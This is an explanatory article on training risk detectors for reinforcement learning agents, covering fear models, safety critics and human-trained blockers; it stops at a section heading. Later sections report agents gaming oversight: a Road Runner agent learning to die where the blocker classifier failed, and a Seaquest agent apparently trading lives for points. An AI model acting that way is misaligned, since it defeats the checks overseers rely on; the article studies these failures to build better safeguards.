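# Learning to detect risky states in reinforcement learning

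## What a risk detector does and how it is judged

In reinforcement learning, a risk detector is a learned function that scores how dangerous a situation is, or how dangerous a particular action would be in it. Engineers attach one to a learning agent so that a person or another program can step in before the agent does irreversible harm. Risk detection is part of safe reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines this field as learning to maximise reward in problems where the agent must also perform acceptably or respect safety limits during training, deployment, or both.

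### Trial and error when an error is final

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that improves by acting. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. Many algorithms estimate a value for each state-action pair, written Q(s, a), and mostly take the action with the highest estimate.

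An agent that always took the action it currently rates best would never learn about the alternatives, so agents commonly pick a random action now and then. García and Fernández point out that an agent exploring at random must visit a bad state before it can label it as bad. A video game restarts after the agent loses a life, but a crashed helicopter cannot fly again. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, make the same point about model-free agents, which learn from experience without building a model of their environment. Without prior knowledge, such an agent avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one, so learning from catastrophes cannot prevent the first one.

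Designers can sometimes write rules by hand to keep an agent out of risky states. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot helicopter with a fixed routine that gains altitude whenever the ground is too close. This works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list everything that could go wrong for an agent that runs a power grid. A learned detector is one way to cover what the list leaves out.

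### Catastrophes, danger states and dead ends

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) uses a five-by-five grid with one goal cell and one lava cell. The agent earns +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping on the lava, and either event ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends after fifty steps with a reward of zero. The earlier *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a similar test, "lava world", in which the bridge across a lava lake moves by one cell between training and test.

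A **catastrophe** is an outcome so bad that it must not happen even once, usually because it is irreversible. In the grid, the catastrophe is stepping on the lava. Running out of time is also a failure, but Kenton and colleagues treat it as acceptable. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) similarly distinguishes actions so costly that the agent should never take them from merely sub-optimal ones, which it may take while learning. Average reward does not capture this distinction. Suppose one policy reaches the goal in 98% of episodes and the lava in 2%, while another reaches the goal in 90% and times out in the rest. Their average returns are 0.96 and 0.90, so an agent that maximises return will prefer the first policy, even though it sometimes ends in lava.

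A **danger state** is a state from which a catastrophe can follow within a small, stated number of steps. The term comes from *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018). The label's usefulness depends heavily on the number of steps. In an open five-by-five grid with lava in the centre cell, where the agent can move up, down, left or right, a limit of one step gives four danger states and a limit of two gives twelve. A limit of four makes every cell except the lava a danger state, so the label no longer distinguishes between them.

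An agent beside the lava can still walk away. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe **locally avoidable** if changing course just before it would still avert it. If two cells leading to the lava are covered with ice, an agent on the ice slides one cell per step towards the lava whatever it chooses, so it can avoid the lava only by staying off the ice. The ice cells are **dead ends**, also called traps. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a dead end as a state from which the bad outcome follows with probability one, regardless of all later actions. The paper suggests that the states bordering a dead end are possibly the most critical ones to flag, since they may offer the last chance to act.

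A dead end, a state from which damage can no longer be avoided, can still have a high reward. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) simulates a gas turbine whose combustion chamber hums and is damaged if the humming grows too strong. Fuel runs from 0 to 1, and the controller can change it by 0.05 per step. At each step the humming is multiplied by twice the new fuel level, subject to a small minimum. Reward rises with fuel and falls with humming, and a reward below −1 counts as damage. The paper's equations give a reward of about 3.2 at fuel 0.9 and humming 1, far above that limit. If the controller then cuts fuel by the full 0.05 at every step, the humming still climbs to about 8.9 by the sixth step, and the reward drops to about −1.7. Cutting more slowly makes the humming worse, so damage is already certain when the reward is 3.2.

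Hans and colleagues call a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee safety starting from it. This class is wider than dead ends because it also includes states from which the agent has a good chance of escape but no guarantee.

### Danger and novelty

A detector may assess whether a state is dangerous, whether an action is dangerous in that state, or whether a state is unlike those in the training data. In the cell to the left of the lava, a detector for states flags the whole cell. A detector for actions flags only the move to the right, not the other three moves. This is more useful to a program that has to find a substitute action.

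Both kinds of danger score depend on an assumption about what the agent will do next. An agent beside the lava faces no risk if it moves carefully, but if it picks among four directions at random, it has a one-in-four chance of stepping in on the next move alone. A **safety critic** estimates the probability or cost of future failure under a given policy, so its estimate depends on how well that policy avoids danger as well as on the agent's surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) points out that a method relying on failure estimates for the agent's current task policy can mistake safe but little-explored states for dead ends. It instead proposes estimating whether recovery is possible at all, which leaves the agent more room to explore.

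**Novelty detection**, also known as out-of-distribution detection, detects only whether a state is unfamiliar. An agent that has trained on the grid for thousands of episodes has passed the lava's edge many times, so a novelty detector does not flag that cell, even though it is one step from catastrophe. If someone repaints the floor in a far corner, the detector flags the corner because the image is unlike anything in the agent's training, even though nothing there can hurt the agent.

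Unfamiliarity still matters because a detector may be less reliable in states unlike those it was trained on. Amodei and colleagues observe that machine-learning systems often perform badly outside their training distribution while remaining confident, and that safety checks built on such systems may fail silently. The danger score for the repainted corner is an extrapolation, so the corner's novelty is a reason to trust the score less. This is a weaker claim than saying that the corner is dangerous.

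Some methods nevertheless treat unfamiliar states as risky. In an earlier approach of their own, García and Fernández set risk to its maximum when a state is more than a set distance from every state in memory, and the agent then follows a teacher's advice. They concede that waiting for that limit may be too late. In robotics, according to *SAFE* (2025), novelty-based detectors count any deviation from successful runs as a failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) relaxes this assumption because recent robot policies often cope with brief and mild unfamiliarity. Its detector adds up novelty over a window of time and combines it with the policy's uncertainty about which action to take. In *EqC*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) instead measure how far the robot's computation of an action departs from the pattern it learned from demonstrations. A person takes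 over only when several scores in a row exceed a threshold.

### Where the training signal comes from, and what follows a warning

The agent's own failures are the most direct source of examples. Lipton and colleagues wait for a catastrophe, then label the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe. This requires a setting, normally a simulation, where failures do no serious harm. To avoid such failures, a person can watch the agent and stop its dangerous actions, and those decisions become the training data for a **blocker**. Fatemi and colleagues instead use recorded outcomes, from intensive-care patients who lived or died.

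Uncertainty can also signal risk. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents separately and combined the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their value estimates into a score, U = αμ + βσ, where α and β are weights. A large σ means that the five estimates differ widely. However, σ can be small even when the estimates are wrong, because agents with similar training can make the same mistake.

Once a warning comes, the simplest response is to block the action. In the procedure of Kenton and colleagues, a classifier checks the action with the highest estimated value. If the predicted probability of catastrophe exceeds a threshold, the program moves to the next-best action, and it ends the episode if no action passes. A **fear model** works more slowly. Lipton and colleagues subtract its score from the agent's learning target, which becomes

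r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, F the predicted probability of a catastrophe soon, and λ the strength of the penalty. This teaches the agent to stay away in future but does not stop the action it is taking now.

An agent can delegate the choice to an expert, which is a person or trusted policy that can act safely. It can stop only where standing still is safe, which is not the case for a helicopter in mid-air. Amodei and colleagues therefore list finding safe actions to take while waiting for human oversight as a separate problem.

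### Misses, false alarms and lead time

A **miss** is a danger that the detector fails to flag, and a **false alarm** is a safe case that it flags. Most detectors output a score, and the designer sets the threshold above which the score counts as a warning. Lowering the threshold catches more dangers but also causes more false alarms. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of monitors for robot policies, shows how large this tradeoff can be. One rule for updating the threshold flagged 29% of failing episodes by their end, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Another flagged 94%, with a false-alarm rate of 8.2%.

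The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots this trade-off at every threshold, with the share of dangerous cases caught on the vertical axis and the share of safe cases flagged on the horizontal. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes it as one number, the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

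Rates per step and rates per episode are not comparable. If a detector has a 1% false-alarm rate on each step and its errors are independent, about 40% of safe fifty-step episodes will contain at least one false alarm.

None of these measures shows whether a warning came in time. **Lead time** is the number of steps between a correct warning and the failure it predicts. A warning on the outer ice cell comes two steps before the lava, which is too late to be useful because by then the agent can no longer avoid the lava. Lipton and colleagues had a similar problem in training. When they labelled too few states before each catastrophe, the fear model reacted only where the catastrophe was already inevitable, and it seemed not to help. Labelling states further back also has a drawback, because Kenton and colleagues found catastrophes much harder to predict ten steps ahead than one.

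Papers define a timely warning differently, and the definition changes the results. *PREFAIL* (2026), on robots that lift and place objects, sets the latest moment at which intervention can still work and counts a correct warning after it as an error. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* counts an alarm as early if it comes before the time of the task's shortest success, even if the failure is already unrecoverable. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) counts a failure as missed unless the alarm stays on continuously until the failure occurs.

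Average lead times can be misleading because they usually cover only the failures that the detector caught. In a comparison in *ReAP* (2026), one robot failure detector had a longer average lead time than the others but caught a limited share of the failures.

### Rare dangers and the cost of one miss

The usefulness of a warning depends on how common danger is, which AUC does not reflect. Saunders and colleagues trained an agent on the video game Pong with one zone of the screen declared catastrophic. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 involved a catastrophic action. Suppose a detector catches every such action and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe steps. Over 100,000 steps, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for one correct warning.

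Early in training, the same agent attempted a catastrophic action about once in 166 observations, so the same detector would raise fewer than two false alarms per real danger. The detector's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, drops sharply just because the agent has improved. The person overseeing the Pong agent needed 0.8 seconds on average to process an observation, so checking the 1,000 false alarms for each real danger would take about 13 minutes. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.001% to produce only one false alarm per real danger.

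The same arithmetic applies to industrial monitoring. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) compared methods for predicting faults in clusters of graphics processors. One method detected every case of a certain fault but raised 121 false alarms, for a precision of 0.047, which implies about six real faults. Requiring several readings to agree before an alarm reduces false alarms but can also miss real faults. For another type of fault, removing that requirement from the study's own method raised the share of faults caught from 42% to 69% but lowered the F1 score, which balances that share against precision, from 0.500 to 0.409.

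Overall accuracy is close to useless under these conditions. A detector that never gives a warning is right on 99.999% of the Pong steps, so it ranks above the detector that catches every danger with 1% false alarms, which is right on about 99%. A false alarm wastes only a step or a minute of someone's attention, while a miss may be catastrophic. Even a low miss rate doesn't give much protection over a long run. If a detector catches 99% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, an agent that attempts 100 of them has a 63% chance that at least one will go undetected.

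Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a very low threshold, accepting many false alarms, and raising it only until the agent can learn its task. They also saw why assuming that the blocker's failures are independent is too optimistic. In another game, the agent found a position where the blocker failed and dying earned extra points, and kept returning to it.

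## Simulations in which agents learn danger from their own failures

An agent in a simulator can gather its own examples of danger by crashing, since a simulated crash uses only computing time. Lipton and colleagues argue that adding a large negative reward for every crash to ordinary reinforcement learning does not work for a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns to estimate Q(s, a). Such an agent learns to avoid the catastrophe but runs into it again later in training.

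### Why agents forget rare dangers

A DQN learns from a buffer of stored experience, in which new steps usually replace the oldest ones. Early in training the buffer holds many crashes, but once the agent has learned to avoid them, the old crashes drop out and no new ones are added. A lookup table would keep its estimate for a state the agent no longer visits, but a network uses the same weights for many states, so each update on safe experience also shifts its estimates for dangerous ones, and there are no new crashes to correct the shift. Keeping all experience only delays the problem. A hundred crashes make up 1% of the first 10,000 steps but only 0.001% of 10 million, when a random batch of 32 steps contains a crash about once in 3,000 batches.

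Lipton and colleagues built a toy problem, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate forgetting. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 left or right at each step, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward equals the position, so it increases up the slope, but a player who goes past either end falls off and dies. A simple solution is to move left above a certain position and right below it. The DQN quickly found a good policy but later collapsed into one that always moves right. In Cart-Pole, a standard pole-balancing task, it settled into a constant rate of catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues also report forgetting in their Pong agent.

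### How intrinsic fear works

The remedy, intrinsic fear, stores what the agent has learned about danger in a separate network with its own data. The designer first chooses a fear radius, the number of steps before a catastrophe that count as dangerous. If the radius is 5 and the agent dies at step 100, the program copies the last 5 states before the death into a danger buffer and the first 95 into a safe buffer. If the agent dies before step 5, every state goes into the danger buffer. The program never discards states from the danger buffer, which is practical because catastrophes are rare.

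After each step, the program trains the fear model on a new batch, half from the danger buffer with the label 1 and half from the safe buffer with the label 0. The even split stops the safe examples from outnumbering the dangerous ones, but it also inflates the scores. If only one state in a hundred is dangerous and the model fits the balanced data perfectly, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a true probability of about 4%. The scores are therefore more reliable for ranking states than for estimating the probability of danger.

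The DQN's learning target then drops by the penalty λF(s′). Suppose λ is 10 and an action earns r = 1 but leads to a state with a best next value of 9 and a fear score of 0.8. The target is then 1 + 9 − 8 = 2 instead of 10. A cautious action that earns nothing and leads to a state with the same next value but a fear score of 0.05 has a target of 0 + 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 instead of 9. The penalty therefore makes the agent prefer the cautious action. Each target depends on the values of later states, so over time the penalty also lowers the value of states well before the danger zone. Lipton and colleagues raise λ gradually from zero because this made training more stable.

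### What the penalty can cost

A penalty might also lead the agent to a worse policy, but Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is perfect, and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone. The policy that is best under the penalty then gives up at most λε of average reward per step. The penalty λ lowers the original best policy's average reward by at most λε. The new policy scores at least as well under the penalty, and removing the penalty cannot lower its score. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. The same inequality implies that the new policy enters the danger zone no more often than the original.

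The bound is useful only if ε is small. With λ = 40, the value used in Adventure Seeker, an ε of 0.025 allows a loss of 1, which is the whole range of the reward. ε is large wherever the best route runs close to the danger. In the five-by-five grid with a limit of four steps, every cell except the lava is a danger state, so ε is 1 and the bound is uninformative. Lipton and colleagues themselves describe a robot barber that earns more reward the closer it shaves, which pulls the best policy towards the states that the theorem assumes it avoids.

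The second theorem covers an imperfect fear model. If the agent plans with its true discount factor, the expected loss shrinks in proportion to λ(V + log(1/δ))/N. Here N is the number of training examples, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a model can fit. The proof has a constant of 3,200, so for a model with V = 1,000 the bound on the classification error drops below 1 only after 3.2 million examples. The theorem therefore supports the claim that more data help, but it gives no usable number for a network of ordinary size. Both theorems concern lost reward, and neither bounds the number of catastrophes during training.

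### Results on toy problems and Atari games

On Adventure Seeker, with a fear radius of 5, every intrinsic-fear agent stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, some agents with a short radius survived for millions of steps, but the bad runs had the late warnings described earlier, with the fear score rising above zero only in the last five moves. Lipton and colleagues therefore set the radius to 20. In the more successful runs, the fear model often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, and they suspect that this gradation helped the DQN correct course early. They also tried replaying catastrophes more often without a fear model, but this did no better than the plain DQN.

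For the Atari games, Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe and used a radius of 5 with λ = 0.5. In Asteroids, the intrinsic-fear agent earned more reward and died less often than the plain DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the DQN never scored within the time limit, while the intrinsic-fear agent learned quickly. In Seaquest, the intrinsic-fear agent earned more reward but died about as often as the DQN. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to sacrifice lives for points. Any penalty carries this risk, because an agent can still choose danger when the reward outweighs the penalty. The game results appear only as learning curves, without a table of death rates, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

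### Safety critics

A fear model has a fixed horizon. A safety critic instead passes the warning backwards from state to state, in the way that ordinary Q-learning passes reward. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define it by the recursive equation

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q_safe(s′, a′)].

I(s) is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise, a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state s′, E is the average over s′ and a′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A failed state has the value 1, and any other state has the discounted average of the values that follow it. If an action leads to failure with probability 0.2 and otherwise to a state with value 0.1, then with γ = 0.9 the action's value is 0.9 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.25.

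The program then removes every action whose value exceeds a threshold, and the agent chooses among the rest in proportion to the probabilities its policy gives them. A threshold of 0.2 blocks the action above, but 0.3 allows it. If no action passes, the agent takes the least risky one. In a simulated task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, Srinivasan and colleagues found that the agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 but crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2.

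The discount factor limits how far ahead the filter works. With γ = 0.9, a failure that is certain to come in 16 steps has a value of 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19, which is below a threshold of 0.2. An agent could therefore enter a long dead end without triggering the filter.

The follow-up policy also affects the filter, because the risk estimate depends on it. On a bridge five steps long, an agent that slips with a probability of 1% per step falls in about 5% of crossings, and one that slips with a probability of 20% falls in about 67%, so a threshold of 0.2 lets only the first agent step onto the bridge. This also causes errors in training, because the stored data come from every policy the agent has had, including the random one it started with. A critic trained on all these data rates careful actions as risky because reckless ones used to follow them. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train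 the critic on recent runs of the filtered policy. The same error can occur with intrinsic fear, because its danger buffer permanently keeps the states in which an early, clumsy agent died.

Srinivasan and colleagues let the agent fail freely in an easier task, then used the critic to filter its actions while it learned a harder one. The failure rate in the harder lava task was 1%, and a simulated four-legged robot fell about a third as often as without the critic. A simulated hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it least often with the critic, although the unfiltered agent did the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the filtered policy stays within the threshold, assuming that the critic is exact, that the easier task covered every state and action met later, and that a safe action always exists.

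Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train the critic to overestimate danger instead of using the easier task. Their training rule raises the failure estimate for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the stored data, so untried actions look dangerous. The agent samples up to 100 actions to find one whose estimated risk is within a threshold. The threshold is (1 − γ)(χ − V), where γ is the discount factor, χ is the failure rate that the designer allows and V is the rate in the previous round of training. If V exceeds χ, the threshold is negative and the agent takes the least risky action it can find.

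In five simulated robot and navigation tasks, this method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Failures still occurred when the designers set χ to zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that an agent whose only safety signal is failure must fail a few times. They prove that, if χ shrinks at the right rate, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. Four times as much training doubles this limit, so failures become rarer on average but may never stop entirely.

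Recent work follows the same pattern. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) applies a critic to options, which are courses of action lasting several steps, on simulated road maps. Agents with a critic trained beforehand committed almost no violations. Those with a critic that learned during the task committed 87% and 83% fewer than the two baselines that also solved the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares a critic that takes only the state as input, and needs a model of the dynamics to judge actions, with one that also takes the action. The second was more robust when disturbances or changed conditions made the model wrong.

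To filter actions, a critic must both recognise dangerous states and rank the actions available in a given state. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested this on robot policies. Critics given the proposed action separated dangerous cases from safe ones with an AUC of 0.778 to 0.864. A critic given only the state also reached 0.864, although it must score every action in a state the same. When the critics given the action had to compare 16 candidates in the same state, their AUC fell to between 0.551 and 0.560, barely better than guessing. Training them to rank did not help. Such a critic can help decide when to stop or call an expert, but it is nearly useless for picking a substitute action. The lower failure rates in the simpler simulations of Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that the problem is not universal.

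### A hazard critic trained on recorded runs

An agent can also learn from other agents' failures. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCAL, which trains only on recorded simulator runs, some safe and some unsafe. Its hazard critic estimates the worst future violation if the agent takes a given action and then acts as safely as possible. A step without a violation counts as −1 and a violation as 25. An action counts as feasible if the estimate is zero or less.

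This definition removes the dependence on a clumsy follow-up policy. A state is infeasible only if every policy eventually violates the limit, so it is a dead end for that violation. In practice the critic is limited to actions similar to those in the recordings, so it cannot account for an escape that nobody recorded. The figure of 25 also sets the balance between misses and false alarms. The critic learns an average over outcomes. An action with a 4% chance of an immediate violation and no danger otherwise averages 0.04 × 25 − 0.96 × 1 = 0.04, and anything riskier counts as infeasible.

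At each step, FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions similar to the recorded ones, discards those rated infeasible, and takes the one with the highest expected reward. If all 16 are rated infeasible, it takes the one with the lowest hazard estimate. Keswani and colleagues tested FOCAL on 26 simulated driving, navigation and movement tasks. It stayed within the cost limit on all of them, and only one of the seven methods they compared it with did the same. However, the limit is an average cost of 5 or 10 per episode, so a policy can pass with regular violations. On one car task, FOCAL's average cost was 9.1 against a limit of 10. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) is stricter and requires that failure never occur, which is closer to the meaning of a catastrophe.

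Keswani and colleagues also checked the critic's ratings of the actions the agent took. They count a step as unsafe if a violation occurs at that step or later in the episode. They call an unsafe step rated feasible a false positive, because their positive label is "feasible". It appears in the table as a miss, because the critic failed to detect the danger.

| Task | Steps checked | Misses (share of unsafe steps) | False alarms (share of safe steps) | Share of steps rated feasible that were safe |
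|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 20,000 | no violations occurred | 9.2% | 100% |
| SwimmerVelocity | 20,000 | no violations occurred | 20.3% | 100% |
| DroneRun | 4,000 | 25.7% | 32.4% | 94.4% |
| CarCircle | 6,000 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 97.0% |
| AntCircle | 9,333 | 22.1% | 31.2% | 89.7% |

On the three tasks with violations, the critic missed between an eighth and a quarter of the unsafe steps. Not every miss is the critic's error, because a later mistake by the policy can make an earlier, harmless step count as unsafe. The main results report an average cost of 0.00 for CarCircle, so the figures for its missed steps apparently come from different runs.

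The false alarms are more serious than they look, because FOCAL takes an action rated infeasible only when the critic has rejected all 16 candidates. On DroneRun this happened in 32% of the safe steps and 74% of the unsafe ones. In some of those unsafe steps a violation was already under way, which the critic can hardly miss. In the others the critic gave a warning, but it rated none of the agent's candidates as safe. Keswani and colleagues therefore claim no guarantee for individual states.

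### Whether a detector can do without failures

All these detectors learned from failures, so they are no use where even the first failure must be prevented. Even on Adventure Seeker, a problem with one variable and two actions, intrinsic fear took up to 14 runs to stop the agent from dying.

Simulation helps only to the extent that the simulator includes the dangers of the real task. Srinivasan and colleagues assume in their proof that pre-training covers every state and action the agent encounters later, and they name unfamiliar inputs to the critic as an open problem. Kenton and colleagues examined a similar problem by testing their catastrophe classifier on gridworlds it had not seen.

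An agent that learns from recorded data need not fail itself, but the agents that produced the data did. To examine how many violations the data need, Keswani and colleagues trained FOCAL on only the 20% of runs with the lowest cost. It stayed within the limit on all three tasks, but its normalised return fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on one task and from 0.83 to 0.27 on another, and hardly changed on the third. Even these runs had average costs of 10 to 19 per episode. Runs without any violation made up less than 3% of the data, too few to train on. The experiment therefore shows that FOCAL can cope with fewer violations, but not whether it could learn from none.

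In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) try to teach an agent about danger from a handful of examples instead of its own failures. In their test environment, Sidewalk, the agent has only a partial view, and a fatal step ends the episode without a penalty it could learn from. They prepared 38 short sequences in which an agent approaches the fatal area within three actions, and 38 in which it moves elsewhere. A network with an external memory stores these examples and compares the agent's last three observations with them. If the similarity to the danger examples exceeds a threshold, the agent receives a negative reward.

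Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps, using a standard learning algorithm, PPO. Agents trained with PPO alone survived for 115 steps on average. With the fear signal, the average was 129 steps at a threshold of 0.25 and 135 at 0.60. At 0.95, where only a close match to the examples triggers the penalty, it was 108, which is worse than with no fear signal. An earlier version that compared single images instead of sequences lasted only 61 steps. It penalised the agent a little at every step, so ending the episode early became the best way to avoid further penalties.

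Longer episodes are weak evidence of safety here. The average task reward was at most 0.001 in every condition, compared with 0.769 for a method that starts from known optimal policies, so the agents survived longer without learning the task. Ending early shortens an episode by at most 150 steps, so an average length of 135 steps means that at least a tenth of the episodes ended early. Most of these ended in death, since the agent hardly ever reached the goal at that threshold. The examples reduced deaths during training but did not prevent them. Sanchez and colleagues advise against using such methods in critical infrastructure, where a badly set threshold could lead to unexpected risks.

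The 38 danger examples show an agent approaching the fatal area. No one has to die to produce them, but someone must already know where the danger is.

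## Experiments in which people label the danger

A person can recognise danger on sight without knowing in advance where it is. Saunders and colleagues relied on this to train their blocker, in a method they call human-intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL).

### From a human overseer to a blocker

At each step, a human overseer sees the state and the agent's proposed action. If the action looks catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward. The program stores every pair of state and proposed action, with a label for whether the overseer blocked the action.

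Two of the researchers oversaw the agent for about 4.5 hours per game, with the game slowed down so that they could react. They then paused the game and trained an image classifier, the blocker, on their labels. The blocker oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Saunders and colleagues chose its threshold to avoid misses, accepting false alarms. In two of the three games, they also weighted the training data so that the few blocked actions counted as much in total as the many safe ones.

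A blocker also needs an action to send in place of the one it blocks. It could learn this from the overseer's choices, but the researchers used simpler rules. In Pong, the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders, it was the agent's own action without firing. In Road Runner, the agent received a penalty and had to choose again until the blocker accepted an action. The blocker always accepted the action it scored as least dangerous, so the agent always had a move available. This rule depends on ranking the actions within a state correctly, which the robot critics in *Detecting Is Not Choosing* could barely do.

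The researchers used only locally avoidable catastrophes, those the agent can prevent at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the games. For example, a Pong paddle about to enter a forbidden zone can still avoid it by moving up. Losing a point, however, may result from a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier, which an overseer would have to recognise when it happened.

### Results in three Atari games

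Nothing in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to count as one: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 of these catastrophes in each game.

With HIRL, the agents caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

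Saunders and colleagues compared this with an agent that kept receiving the penalty after the human phase but had no blocker. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the best total score, so no score could offset a catastrophe. This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

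The blocked Pong agent still attempted catastrophes after mastering the game. This might have been because it picks its actions at random, according to the probabilities in its policy, or because of the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues had described. To find out, the researchers switched the randomness and the learning on and off separately and counted how often the trained agent attempted a catastrophe.

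| How the agent picks its action | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | On | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable action | On | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | Off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | Off | 0 (0) |

The rate of attempts was more than six times higher when the randomness was removed but learning continued. Attempts became rarer only when learning stopped, which suggests that the agent was forgetting. The policy's probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3, even after the agent had mastered the game. A blocker therefore has to stay in place for as long as the agent learns.

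The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with other network designs, by one with a different learning algorithm, and by one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Pong was easier than Road Runner, though, because the blocker only has to recognise where the paddle is and which way it is about to move.

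### How an agent found the blocker's errors

Learning agents are known to find a loophole in Road Runner. If the player dies at the right moment, part of the first level repeats, and an agent can earn more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. A perfect blocker would close the loophole by preventing every death on the first level.

The first version of the blocker kept deaths rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. Videos showed that the blocker still prevented the usual version of the trick, but the agent had found another. The agent ran along the very top of the screen to the right corner and waited there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The top of the screen looks different from the rest of the game, which presumably misled the classifier.

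The agent had no information about the blocker. It received a penalty for every dangerous action that the blocker caught, but a death that the blocker missed brought no penalty and earned extra points. Ordinary learning therefore pushed the agent towards dangerous actions that the blocker missed. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong. A low miss rate on stored frames is weak evidence of safety here, because the agent returns to the situations where the blocker fails. The agent found these situations even though the blocker had trained on the same game.

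The researchers then checked the 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The overseers' errors had apparently caused much of the failure, although retraining alone could have changed which situations fooled the classifier. Even at the lower rate, an agent would die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

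### The cost of human labels

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend with the formula

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ the number of observations per catastrophic one, and N the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The human time needed to train a blocker depends mostly on ρ, which is higher when the agent is already safer. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, the paper's lower limit for a person, it would take 14 days.

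Dangers that appear late in a task also take a lot of human time to label, because a person has to watch the agent until it reaches them. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges to fall from, and watching that many frames would take a person at least a year.

There is sometimes a simple way to lower ρ. In Space Invaders, the agent learned to stay to the left of the leftmost barrier, where it received no penalties. The overseer therefore saw hardly any shots at the other two barriers, and the researchers estimated that collecting enough would take 70 hours. They avoided this by starting the agent in the centre or on the right of the screen in some episodes.

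They also suggest letting the overseer rest while the agent is far from danger. But the program that calls the overseer back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, the same requirement that made the blocker hard to train.

### Asking about imagined behaviour

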